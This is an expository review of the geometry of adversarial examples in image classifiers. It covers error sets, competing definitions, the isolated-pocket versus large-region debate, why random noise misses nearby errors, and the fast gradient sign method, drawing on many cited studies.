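# Tilted decision boundaries, adversarial pockets and concentration of measure: why small changes fool accurate classifiers

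## Accurate classifiers with errors close by

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose answers depend on millions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. Engineers then test the network on pictures not used in training, and the scores are high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and 91% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

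Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could produce an image very hard to tell from the original that the network got wrong. They named these images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, they took pictures that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, recognised correctly, and altered them until AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. The average alteration over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 per colour value, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). That is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness. They found the alterations with an optimisation procedure that searched for the smallest change that would yield the chosen wrong label. The first explanation proposed was that such errors sit in rare "pockets" that random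 sampling would hardly ever hit.

Small changes still fool accurate classifiers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report on a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% if an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained on altered images (adversarial training) do much better, but the best one in Bunzel's catalogue still drops from 93.6% to 75.28% under the same attack. So about one in five of the images it labels correctly has a mislabelled image within that range.

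### Images as points in a cube

The geometric explanations all start by treating an image as a point. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is the input dimension, n, which is 150,528 for ImageNet images at their usual size. Distances in this cube follow Pythagoras's theorem, as they do in three dimensions.

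A classifier f must label every point of the cube, including the vast majority that look like television static. The points with the same label make up that label's decision region. The regions fill the cube without overlapping, and the surface where they meet is the decision boundary.

Real pictures take up very little of this space. Researchers model them as lying on or near a data manifold, a thin set of much lower dimension, like a one-dimensional wire strung across a three-dimensional room. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives each class its own manifold and emphasises the codimension, which is the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension. The wire has codimension 2, because there are two independent directions leading off it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions,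 so their codimension is roughly 3,050. The method, which uses distances between neighbouring images, tends to underestimate the dimension, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, more than 2,800 directions would lead off the manifold. A change that stays within the set of realistic images is called on-manifold, and one that leaves it is called off-manifold.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then put a tube around each manifold, consisting of every point within distance ε of it. The manifold has fewer dimensions than the cube, but the tube has just as many. A classifier can therefore be right at every point on the manifold and wrong at many points in the tube around it. For them, an adversarial example is a point in the tube around one class that the classifier assigns to another.

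"Within distance ε" usually refers to distance in one of two norms. For a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ, the L2 norm is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the L∞ norm is the largest single |δⱼ|. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 length of 1.74. An attacker limited only to an L2 length of 1.74 could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the others alone, which has an L∞ size of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the boundary farthest from the data in one norm is in general not the farthest in the other, so a robustness figure holds only for the norm used to measure it.

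At higher resolutions the changes can be tiny by either measure. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet50, a widely used network, that they had fine-tuned on food photographs of 400 by 400 pixels. A mean squared change of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ or less fooled the network on 90% of the photographs it had classified correctly. A change of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ equals a third of a brightness step per value, or an L2 length of about 0.9 in a cube whose diagonal is 693.

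### The error set and its two measures

Write c(x) for the true label of an image x, which in practice means the label people would give it. The error set E contains every point where f(x) ≠ c(x). Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attach two numbers to it:

- μ(E) is the probability that an image drawn from the data distribution falls in E. The error rate on test images estimates it.
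- d(E) is the average L2 distance from an image drawn from the data distribution to the nearest point of E.

An accurate classifier has a small μ(E). The puzzle, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, is that d(E) turns out to be small too.

Robust accuracy, the figure that fell to 0% above, is the share of test images with no error within a fixed distance ε, so it is closely related to d(E). Both are hard to compute exactly, because an attack can find an error near an image but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest one. A measured d(E) is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Salvatore and colleagues note that the same is true of measured robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find errors that the known ones missed.

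A two-dimensional example shows how a set can be both rare and near. Suppose many dots are scattered on a long wall, following a bell curve in each direction, with a standard deviation of one metre horizontally and one centimetre vertically. If the classifier is wrong everywhere above a horizontal line 3.7 centimetres over the middle of the scatter, about one dot in 10,000 lies above the line, so μ(E) is 0.01% and d(E) is about 3.7 centimetres. If the classifier is instead wrong everywhere to the right of a vertical line 3.7 metres from the middle, d(E) is about 3.7 metres, but μ(E) is the same, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from a test score.

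Gilmer and colleagues built both versions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 values each, by cutting the space with a flat plane and counting everything on the far side as error. When they cut across a low-variance direction, one along which the digits hardly differ, μ(E) was 0.01% and d(E) was 0.084. When they cut across a high-variance direction, μ(E) was 1% and d(E) was 6.59. They also trained an ordinary network on the same digits. Its μ(E) was 0.7% and its d(E) was 1.3, so its errors were about five times closer than an error set of similar size has to be.

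For photographs the distances can be even smaller. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a picture of a panda and found an image only 0.024 away in L2 that their ImageNet network labelled an indri, a kind of lemur. Counting this as an error means assuming that the altered picture still shows a panda. That assumption is uncontroversial for such a small change, but it needs more care for larger changes and in proofs about all possible classifiers.

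### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, a point within distance ε of x. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers decide whether such an attack worked by comparing the classifier's new answer, f(x′), with one of three different things.

| Definition | The attack succeeds when | If the classifier is perfect |
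|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | It can still succeed |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | It can never succeed |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | It can still succeed |

The three tests agree when the classifier is right about the original, so that f(x) = c(x), and the change leaves the true class alone, so that c(x′) = c(x). Then f(x), c(x′) and c(x) are all the same label. The term usually refers to this case, where a change too slight to alter what the image shows makes the classifier wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that both conditions almost always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice of test hardly affects measurements on real networks.

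When the first condition fails, the effect is modest. An image that the classifier already gets wrong is in the error region, at distance zero, but the changed-prediction test still requires the prediction to change, possibly to the right answer. If the classifier is 95% accurate, this affects one image in twenty.

When the second condition fails, the two tests can give opposite verdicts. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by hand, changing each pixel value by up to 0.4, and asked people to label the results. People now saw a different digit in 88% of cases. The researchers then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label on 87% of test images under any change of that size. It agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the altered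 digits. This classifier is very robust by the corrupted-instance test because it keeps the original label, but the error-region test counts it as wrong on most of the altered digits because that label is no longer correct.

Diochnos and colleagues analyze a setting where the gap can be calculated. Inputs are strings of bits, each on or off with equal chance, and the true rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all on. Suppose the true rule checks ten bits and the learned rule checks those ten plus thirty irrelevant ones. The learned rule is wrong only when the ten are all on and at least one of the thirty is off, which happens in about one string in a thousand, so it is 99.9% accurate. An attacker must switch on every off bit among the forty, around 20 flips, to change the learned rule's answer on a typical string. The attacker can cause an error by switching on only the off bits among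 the ten, around 5 flips, because the true answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule still gives "no". The classifier is therefore about four times as robust when robustness is measured by the flips needed to change its answer as when it is measured by the flips needed to reach an error.

Which classifier is best also depends on the definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case, where the attacker can move an input anywhere in the space. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is then best under the corrupted-instance test, while the true rule is best under the error-region test.

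Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable mean different things under different definitions. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the error-region definition, so its result applies only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. A theorem about changed predictions also covers perfect classifiers, but some of its "adversarial examples" may be inputs whose true class has changed, like a 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5.

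### Two separate questions

Measurements leave little doubt that trained classifiers have decision boundaries close to the data. Why the boundaries are so close is a question about training. Real images constrain the boundary only where there are images, and an explanation based on training has to account for how close the boundary is to them in the thousands of directions in which the data hardly vary. If such an explanation is right, a different way of training might give a different boundary.

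Whether any classifier could keep its errors far from most inputs depends on the data and the space, regardless of training. The main argument that none could relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to put nearly all their probability close to any set that holds half of it. Writers often confuse this question with why trained classifiers have errors close by, and it is easy to mistake an explanation of those errors for an answer about all classifiers.

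On MNIST, an error set of 1% can lie at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits, so a low error rate does not by itself force errors as close as the trained network's 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no theorem that ignores how the classifier was produced could explain the difference on that data. They did not show that anyone can train a classifier with such a distant error set, and handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs.

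Human eyesight seems to be a second reason, since the changes that fool networks do not fool people, but how strong this evidence is depends on the definition. People cannot fail the error-region test, because their judgement determines the true label. Their answers could change under the changed-prediction test, so it is a real finding that they stay the same under changes of this size. This suggests that at least one classifier of natural images withstands changes that fool the trained networks.

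## Adversarial pockets: isolated holes or large regions

Szegedy and colleagues offered their idea of rare pockets only as an analogy. They suggested that the set of images that fool a network is extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so almost every test image has such an image next to it. If that were right, μ(E) and d(E) would both be close to zero, which is roughly what people measure.

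### A classifier that is wrong on every rational number

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the analogy exact in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* with a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number (any fraction of two whole numbers) incorrectly, so it labels π "positive" and 22/7 "negative".

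Its test accuracy is perfect because the rational numbers have total length zero. If we list them in some order and cover the first with an interval of length η/2, the second with one of length η/4, and so on, the intervals have a total length of at most η, which can be as small as we like. A number drawn from a bell curve is therefore irrational with probability 1, and μ(E) = 0. But every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. For example, cutting off the decimals of π after five places gives 3.14159, which is rational, mislabelled and less than 0.000003 away from π. So d(E) = 0 too. Adding random noise would not expose the errors either, since π plus a random amount is irrational with probability 1.

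The analogy fits the facts, but Tanay and Griffin point out that it does not explain why a network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues thought the high non-linearity of deep networks made the pockets possible, but did not describe how training would create them.

The analogy with the rational numbers also cannot be literally true. A network computes a score for each label, and the scores change continuously with the image. Suppose the correct label leads by a margin m, and no score can change by more than L per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most 2L per unit, so there is no error within a distance of m/(2L). Szegedy and colleagues themselves calculated finite limits on how fast the scores can change in real networks. Every image whose correct label has the highest score therefore has a ball around it, possibly tiny, that contains no errors, whereas every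 interval around π contains rational numbers.

The boundaries differ as well. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the decision boundary as the points with differently labelled points arbitrarily close to them. By that definition, the boundary of the rational-number classifier is the entire number line. For networks built from smooth functions, Burfitt and colleagues expect the boundary to consist of a finite number of smooth surfaces, each with one dimension fewer than the input space.

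A weaker version of the idea could still be true. The errors might form many small, separate islands, scattered so finely that at least one lies near every image. Others doubted this early on. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues expected errors to fill contiguous regions, and that Tanay and Griffin proposed a single smooth boundary running close to the data. These accounts lead to different predictions about what lies between two nearby errors, whether the errors connect to anything, and how sharply the boundary bends.

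### Early tests on digits and photographs

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which changing an image could fool a digit classifier. They looked for changes at right angles to one another, each with an L2 length of at most 5, and assumed that the network behaves almost linearly near the original image.

A flat decision boundary limits how many orthogonal directions an attacker can use to cross it. Suppose the boundary lies at distance m from the input, and the attacker may make changes of length B. A change crosses the boundary if its direction has a component of at least α = m/B pointing straight at it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these components over k orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most (B/m)². An attacker allowed five times the minimum distance can have up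 to 25 orthogonal directions that all cross the boundary.

On a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per digit. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a second network, hence the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions. They then mixed the directions at random, keeping the length at 5. The mixtures fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. This is hard to explain if the pockets are separate islands, because many mixtures should have landed in the gaps. The agreement between networks is also evidence against islands, at least if the islands are accidents of one network's training.

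The figure of 25 itself deserves less weight. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the counts fell to 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred. A length of 5 is also large, since the average distance to the boundary in one of Tramèr and colleagues' digit networks was 1.64. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a further flaw. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered images to the permitted range of pixel values after computing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 digits, no pair of directions was still exactly orthogonal. The success of the mixtures seems more reliable, because it does not depend on exact right angles.

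In 2018, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* whether all images with the same predicted label form one connected region. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between two such images. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats this on each half of the path.

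They tried this on an ImageNet network with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and an altered noise image. They found a path for every pair, on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line. The pairs with an adversarial example matter most here because they suggest that adversarial examples are not isolated. If the network calls an altered bus an ostrich, a path connects the altered bus to photographs that the network also calls ostriches. The researchers checked the label only at closely spaced points along each path, so the results are strong evidence but not proof. The region around a path could also be narrow, so connection alone does not show that a region is large.

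Curvature measurements help distinguish isolated pockets from large regions. A small round pocket of radius r has a boundary with curvature 1/r in every direction. In two small networks, Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions. Where it curved, it tended to bend away from the image.

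He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, constructed adversarial examples that kept their wrong label under small further changes, so these errors had some space around them. However, the distances to the surrounding boundaries, and the classes beyond them, did not resemble those around ordinary images. An image misclassified as an ostrich can lie in the same connected region as real ostrich images but have quite different surroundings.

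### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They studied two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, and for each compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one.

For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest change that produced a wrong label while keeping every pixel value within range. It then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best direction available at each step and never revises earlier choices. The researchers stopped the search at 50 directions, which it reached for all 100 images.

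The accuracies they report at different lengths imply the counts below. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, for which some change of at most that L2 length along the given direction caused an error.

| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
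| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, shifts each value by a little over two brightness steps. In the ordinary network, for every image, a change of that length in any of the first ten directions leads to an error.

This result means that either the boundary bends around the image or other stretches of boundary lie close by on other sides. If there were only a single flat boundary, the first direction would point straight at it, and every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to it and never cross it. Even if the search, which is approximate, got the first direction slightly wrong, the later crossings would be much farther away.

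Scattered islands could produce the same counts if there were enough of them, but the two pictures differ in what lies between the directions. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first two changes, the first three, and so on up to 50, and located the boundary along each by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval containing a change of label. If the errors were islands, many of these directions should have passed between them and gone much farther before the label changed. The distance to the boundary was usually not much greater between the original directions than along them, though in a minority of cases it was. It grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few.

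Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each, counting it as positive where the boundary bends towards the image. Every boundary point they measured had some positive and some negative curvature. In the ordinary networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. This agreement matters because Paiton and colleagues also tested a published curvature formula, identical to the one Fawzi and colleagues printed, and it gave badly wrong values on spheres of known curvature. They allow that the earlier calculations may have been right in practice.

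In the ordinary networks, the boundary between an image and its adversarial examples was more curved than the boundary between two test images. Adversarial training flattened both, especially the one close to the images. The difference was much smaller in randomly chosen subspaces, so the boundary bends most in the directions an attacker would choose. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the network design did.

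Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. That seems right for CIFAR-10, but the search stopped at fifty directions, 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, to save computing time, so nobody knows how much farther the nearby boundary extends. The fifty directions are also far from typical. According to *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), the success of an L2 attack confined to a random subspace depends on the length of the change multiplied by the square root of the share of dimensions available. In 50 random dimensions out of 3,072, an attacker would therefore need a change about eight times as long as in the full space.

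The samples between the directions make the boundary look closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues discarded every boundary point outside the permitted pixel range, and distant points are more likely to fall outside it than close ones. They kept at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The counts in the table do not have this bias, because the search kept those changes within range. Binary search can also skip a thin island and find a later crossing, so a few small pockets could exist alongside the large regions.

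The case is weaker for handwritten digits. More than 95% of MNIST images yielded fewer than 30 directions. In six-dimensional subspaces around the digits, the ordinary network's boundary was out of range 90% of the time. Most digit pixels are already fully black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues go further and argue that the region a network assigns to any class fills almost the whole input space. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the images to which it gives that class with a probability above 0.9. For "cat", the manifold includes photographs of cats and any patch of static that the network classifies as a cat with a probability above that threshold.

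They measured its dimension from up to a million samples. Each sample started as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then changed the image step by step to increase the probability of the chosen class, and stopped as soon as that probability passed 0.9.

The participation ratio summarises how many directions such a cloud of samples spreads out in. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along its principal axes, the ratio is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ². Three equal variances give exactly 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the spread is along one axis. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the perceptual manifolds had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real images of one class had a ratio of about 10. (The method behind the earlier figure of about 20 put the perceptual manifolds at 500 or more.)

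The gap was just as wide elsewhere. A standard ImageNet network gave a value of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave about the same value for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

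(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The sixths come from the cube. A coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the difference between two of them has variance 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that amount. In the other d directions, the random point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

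They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the value for real images. The squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. For the most robust networks, a few samples resembled their intended class. Some samples from one network with a robust accuracy of 71% were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, and its perceptual manifolds for those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

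### Does a high dimension mean a large region?

The figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because every sample began as noise that already had nearly that dimension. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the participation ratio measured from a limited number of samples. When all the pixel values are observed, the reciprocal of the measured ratio is about 1/N + 1/γ, where N is the number of samples and γ is the true ratio. For a million samples of pure noise in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 3,063, so the starting images would have had almost the same measured ratio before anyone altered them.

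For a standard network, the alterations are also very small. The squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample is close to zero, while the noise has a total variance of 3,072/12, or 256, so the sample is little more than its starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that these samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, as expected. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, similarly warns that noise equally strong in all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

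Inferring volume from dimension is also doubtful, because the participation ratio used to measure dimension does not depend on size. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a region with 3,060 dimensions must contain exponentially more images than one with 10. But the largest ball that fits inside the CIFAR-10 cube has the maximum ratio of 3,072 and takes up less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume. Their distance formula depends on size as well as dimension. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but very small radii gives an expected squared distance of about 512, the same as a single point.

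The ratio does not rule out the pocket picture. If the perceptual manifold consisted of a million specks scattered at random through the cube, samples from it would spread out equally in all directions, and the measured ratio would still be about 3,063.

The experiment establishes that practically any noise image is very close to an image that a standard network confidently classifies as "cat", and to one for each other class. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter and varied between networks in the same way. These results are good evidence that every class is nearby, but they don't show how much of the cube each class occupies.

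The correlation across the 18 networks also needs careful interpretation. In a robust network the search has to move farther from the starting noise, so the finished sample depends more on the network and less on the noise. This alone would tend to lower the measured dimension as the distance grows. But the recognisable animals did not come from the noise, so for the most robust networks the measurement does reflect something about the networks themselves.

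An earlier experiment by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), avoids the noise. They started from a training image of another class and searched a random flat slice through it for an image that the network confidently assigned to the target class. A slice and a region usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, which puts the dimension of each class region above 3,000.

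So the high dimension does not come from the noise alone. But this method does not give a volume either, because it measures how wide a region looks from the starting image, and a small region nearby can look as wide as a large one far away. Fort and colleagues also found that networks more robust to ordinary image corruption, such as blur, had higher-dimensional regions, the opposite of the trend that Salvatore and colleagues report for adversarial attacks. The two studies test different kinds of robustness and measure dimension differently, but the conflict makes it hard to treat high dimension as the general cause of fragility.

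"Pocket" is therefore still a fair word for how rarely data fall into these regions, but it describes their shape poorly. Around CIFAR-10 images, the errors extend across at least dozens of directions, and the ImageNet paths connect errors to regions that also contain ordinary photographs. A large region can contain very little data. In the example of dots on a wall, the error region above the horizontal line is connected and has no upper limit, yet hardly any dots fall inside it.

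## Why random noise misses what a chosen change reaches

An image can lie close to an error and still be classified correctly after random noise is added, because in a space of many dimensions a random push is very unlikely to move it far toward the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin point out that a drawing on paper is misleading here. On paper, a random push a few times longer than the gap between a point and a line will often move the point across. If images sat near decision boundaries in the same way, random noise would quickly expose the errors next to them.

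### How far a random change gets

A random direction in n dimensions can be written as an arrow of length 1 with components u₁ to uₙ. By Pythagoras's theorem, u₁² + … + uₙ² = 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/n and a typical component has a size of about 1/√n. Because the axes can be rotated freely, the same holds for the arrow's component along any direction fixed in advance, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. This is a simple case of concentration of measure. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√n is about 0.018, and a component of 0.1 or more occurs about once in 70 million tries.

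If a flat boundary lies at distance 1 from an image, a change aimed straight at the boundary needs a length of 1 to reach it. A change in a random direction typically needs a length of about √3,072, or 55, and one that points away from the boundary never reaches it.

Gaussian noise changes each value by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The component of this noise towards the boundary follows the same bell curve, whichever way the boundary faces. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The noise as a whole is about σ√n long, because it has n components whose squares average σ².

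| σ per value | Typical length of the noise | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1 | below 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.43 | 24 | 1% |
| 1 | 55 | 16% |

For noise to cross the boundary even 1% of the time, σ must be about 0.43, which makes the noise about 24 times as long as the shortest path to the boundary. Two images of pure static are typically about 22.6 apart in this space, so noise of that length obscures most of the picture. The probability of crossing, Φ(−1/σ), depends on σ and not on the number of dimensions. Dimension matters only because, for the same σ, the noise is longer when there are more values to disturb.

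### Curved boundaries

Real decision boundaries are curved, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how much they can curve before the √n gap no longer holds. It considers an attacker who picks the shortest change that fools the classifier within a random subspace of k dimensions. With k = 1 the attacker is limited to a random line, and with k = n there is no restriction. If the boundary is flat, the best change follows the projection of the shortest unrestricted change onto the subspace. The squared length of that projection averages k/n of the original squared length, so the attacker needs a change about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one.

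They measured how curved a boundary is at a given point by the largest ball that touches it there and fits on one side. Let R be the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes, and r the distance from the image to that boundary. They proved that the √(n/k) rule still holds, up to constant factors, if R is at least about 5n/k times r, or more when k is small. A rough calculation shows where n/k comes from. The change must be about r√(n/k) long to reach the boundary, and it runs mostly alongside it. Over that distance, a surface of radius R curves away from a flat one by about r²n/(2kR), which has to be small compared with r. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the proof requires R to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

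They tested the rule on 1,000 random images for each of four networks, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average change needed was within 10% of the prediction. For ImageNet, even the smallest of these subspaces had about 1,500 dimensions, so this was not a test of pure noise. For a single random direction they showed one example, in which clearly visible noise turned a cauliflower into an "artichoke". They also estimated the boundary's curvature from flat slices through it. The estimates met their condition for subspaces as small as a thousandth of the dimensions, though a slice can miss the places where the boundary curves most.

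The rule is less reassuring than the √n gap suggests, because an attacker needs very little freedom in choosing the change. Fawzi and colleagues limited themselves to overlaying faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which left them about one in every 228 dimensions to work with. They still fooled a network with a change that nobody could see.

### Predicting the nearest error from errors in noise

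For a flat boundary, the formula also gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error 0.23 from the image. Typical noise would be about 0.17 long in three dimensions, but it is about 5.54 long in 3,072 dimensions, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

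Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than expected. They conclude that such close errors can be explained without a strange boundary, since a network that makes some mistakes in heavy noise should have errors at about that distance.

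The prediction can fail badly for individual images. For the panda, noise at σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.246. The attack found a miniature poodle at 0.189, which is fairly close. But the nearest error found, an indri, was only 0.024 away. A flat boundary at that distance would turn 38% of the noisy copies into indris, so either the network misclassifies noisy copies very often or the boundary soon curves away.

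Ford and colleagues also measured distances from the noisy copies, where a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier. If a share μ of the copies are errors, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and the five networks they tested came close to it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an error lies this close to the original image, because a classifier could be right everywhere near the original and wrong farther out.

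A network that resists small adversarial changes can be less robust to random noise than an ordinary network. Through adversarial training, one MNIST network learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Two years before the work on curved boundaries, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced adversarial examples to the way a classifier adds up its evidence. The argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and compares the total, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with a threshold.

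1. Image files discard differences below some size ε in each value, so a sensible classifier should ignore any change η that alters no value by more than ε.
2. Because the score is linear, such a change adds w·η to it, whatever the image.
3. An attacker can add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes ε|wⱼ|, and the score moves by εmn, where m is the mean size of the weights.
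4. The limit ε does not depend on n, so with enough dimensions many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score.
5. Deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the score typically moves by only εm√n, so the chosen change is √n times as effective. For example, with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and changes of one brightness step, the chosen change moves the score by 0.12 and a random one moves it by about 0.002.

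The argument led to an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It works out whether raising each input value would make the network's answer better or worse, then shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. The attack calculates the slope only once, so its high success rate against a deep network is good evidence that the network is roughly linear over these distances.

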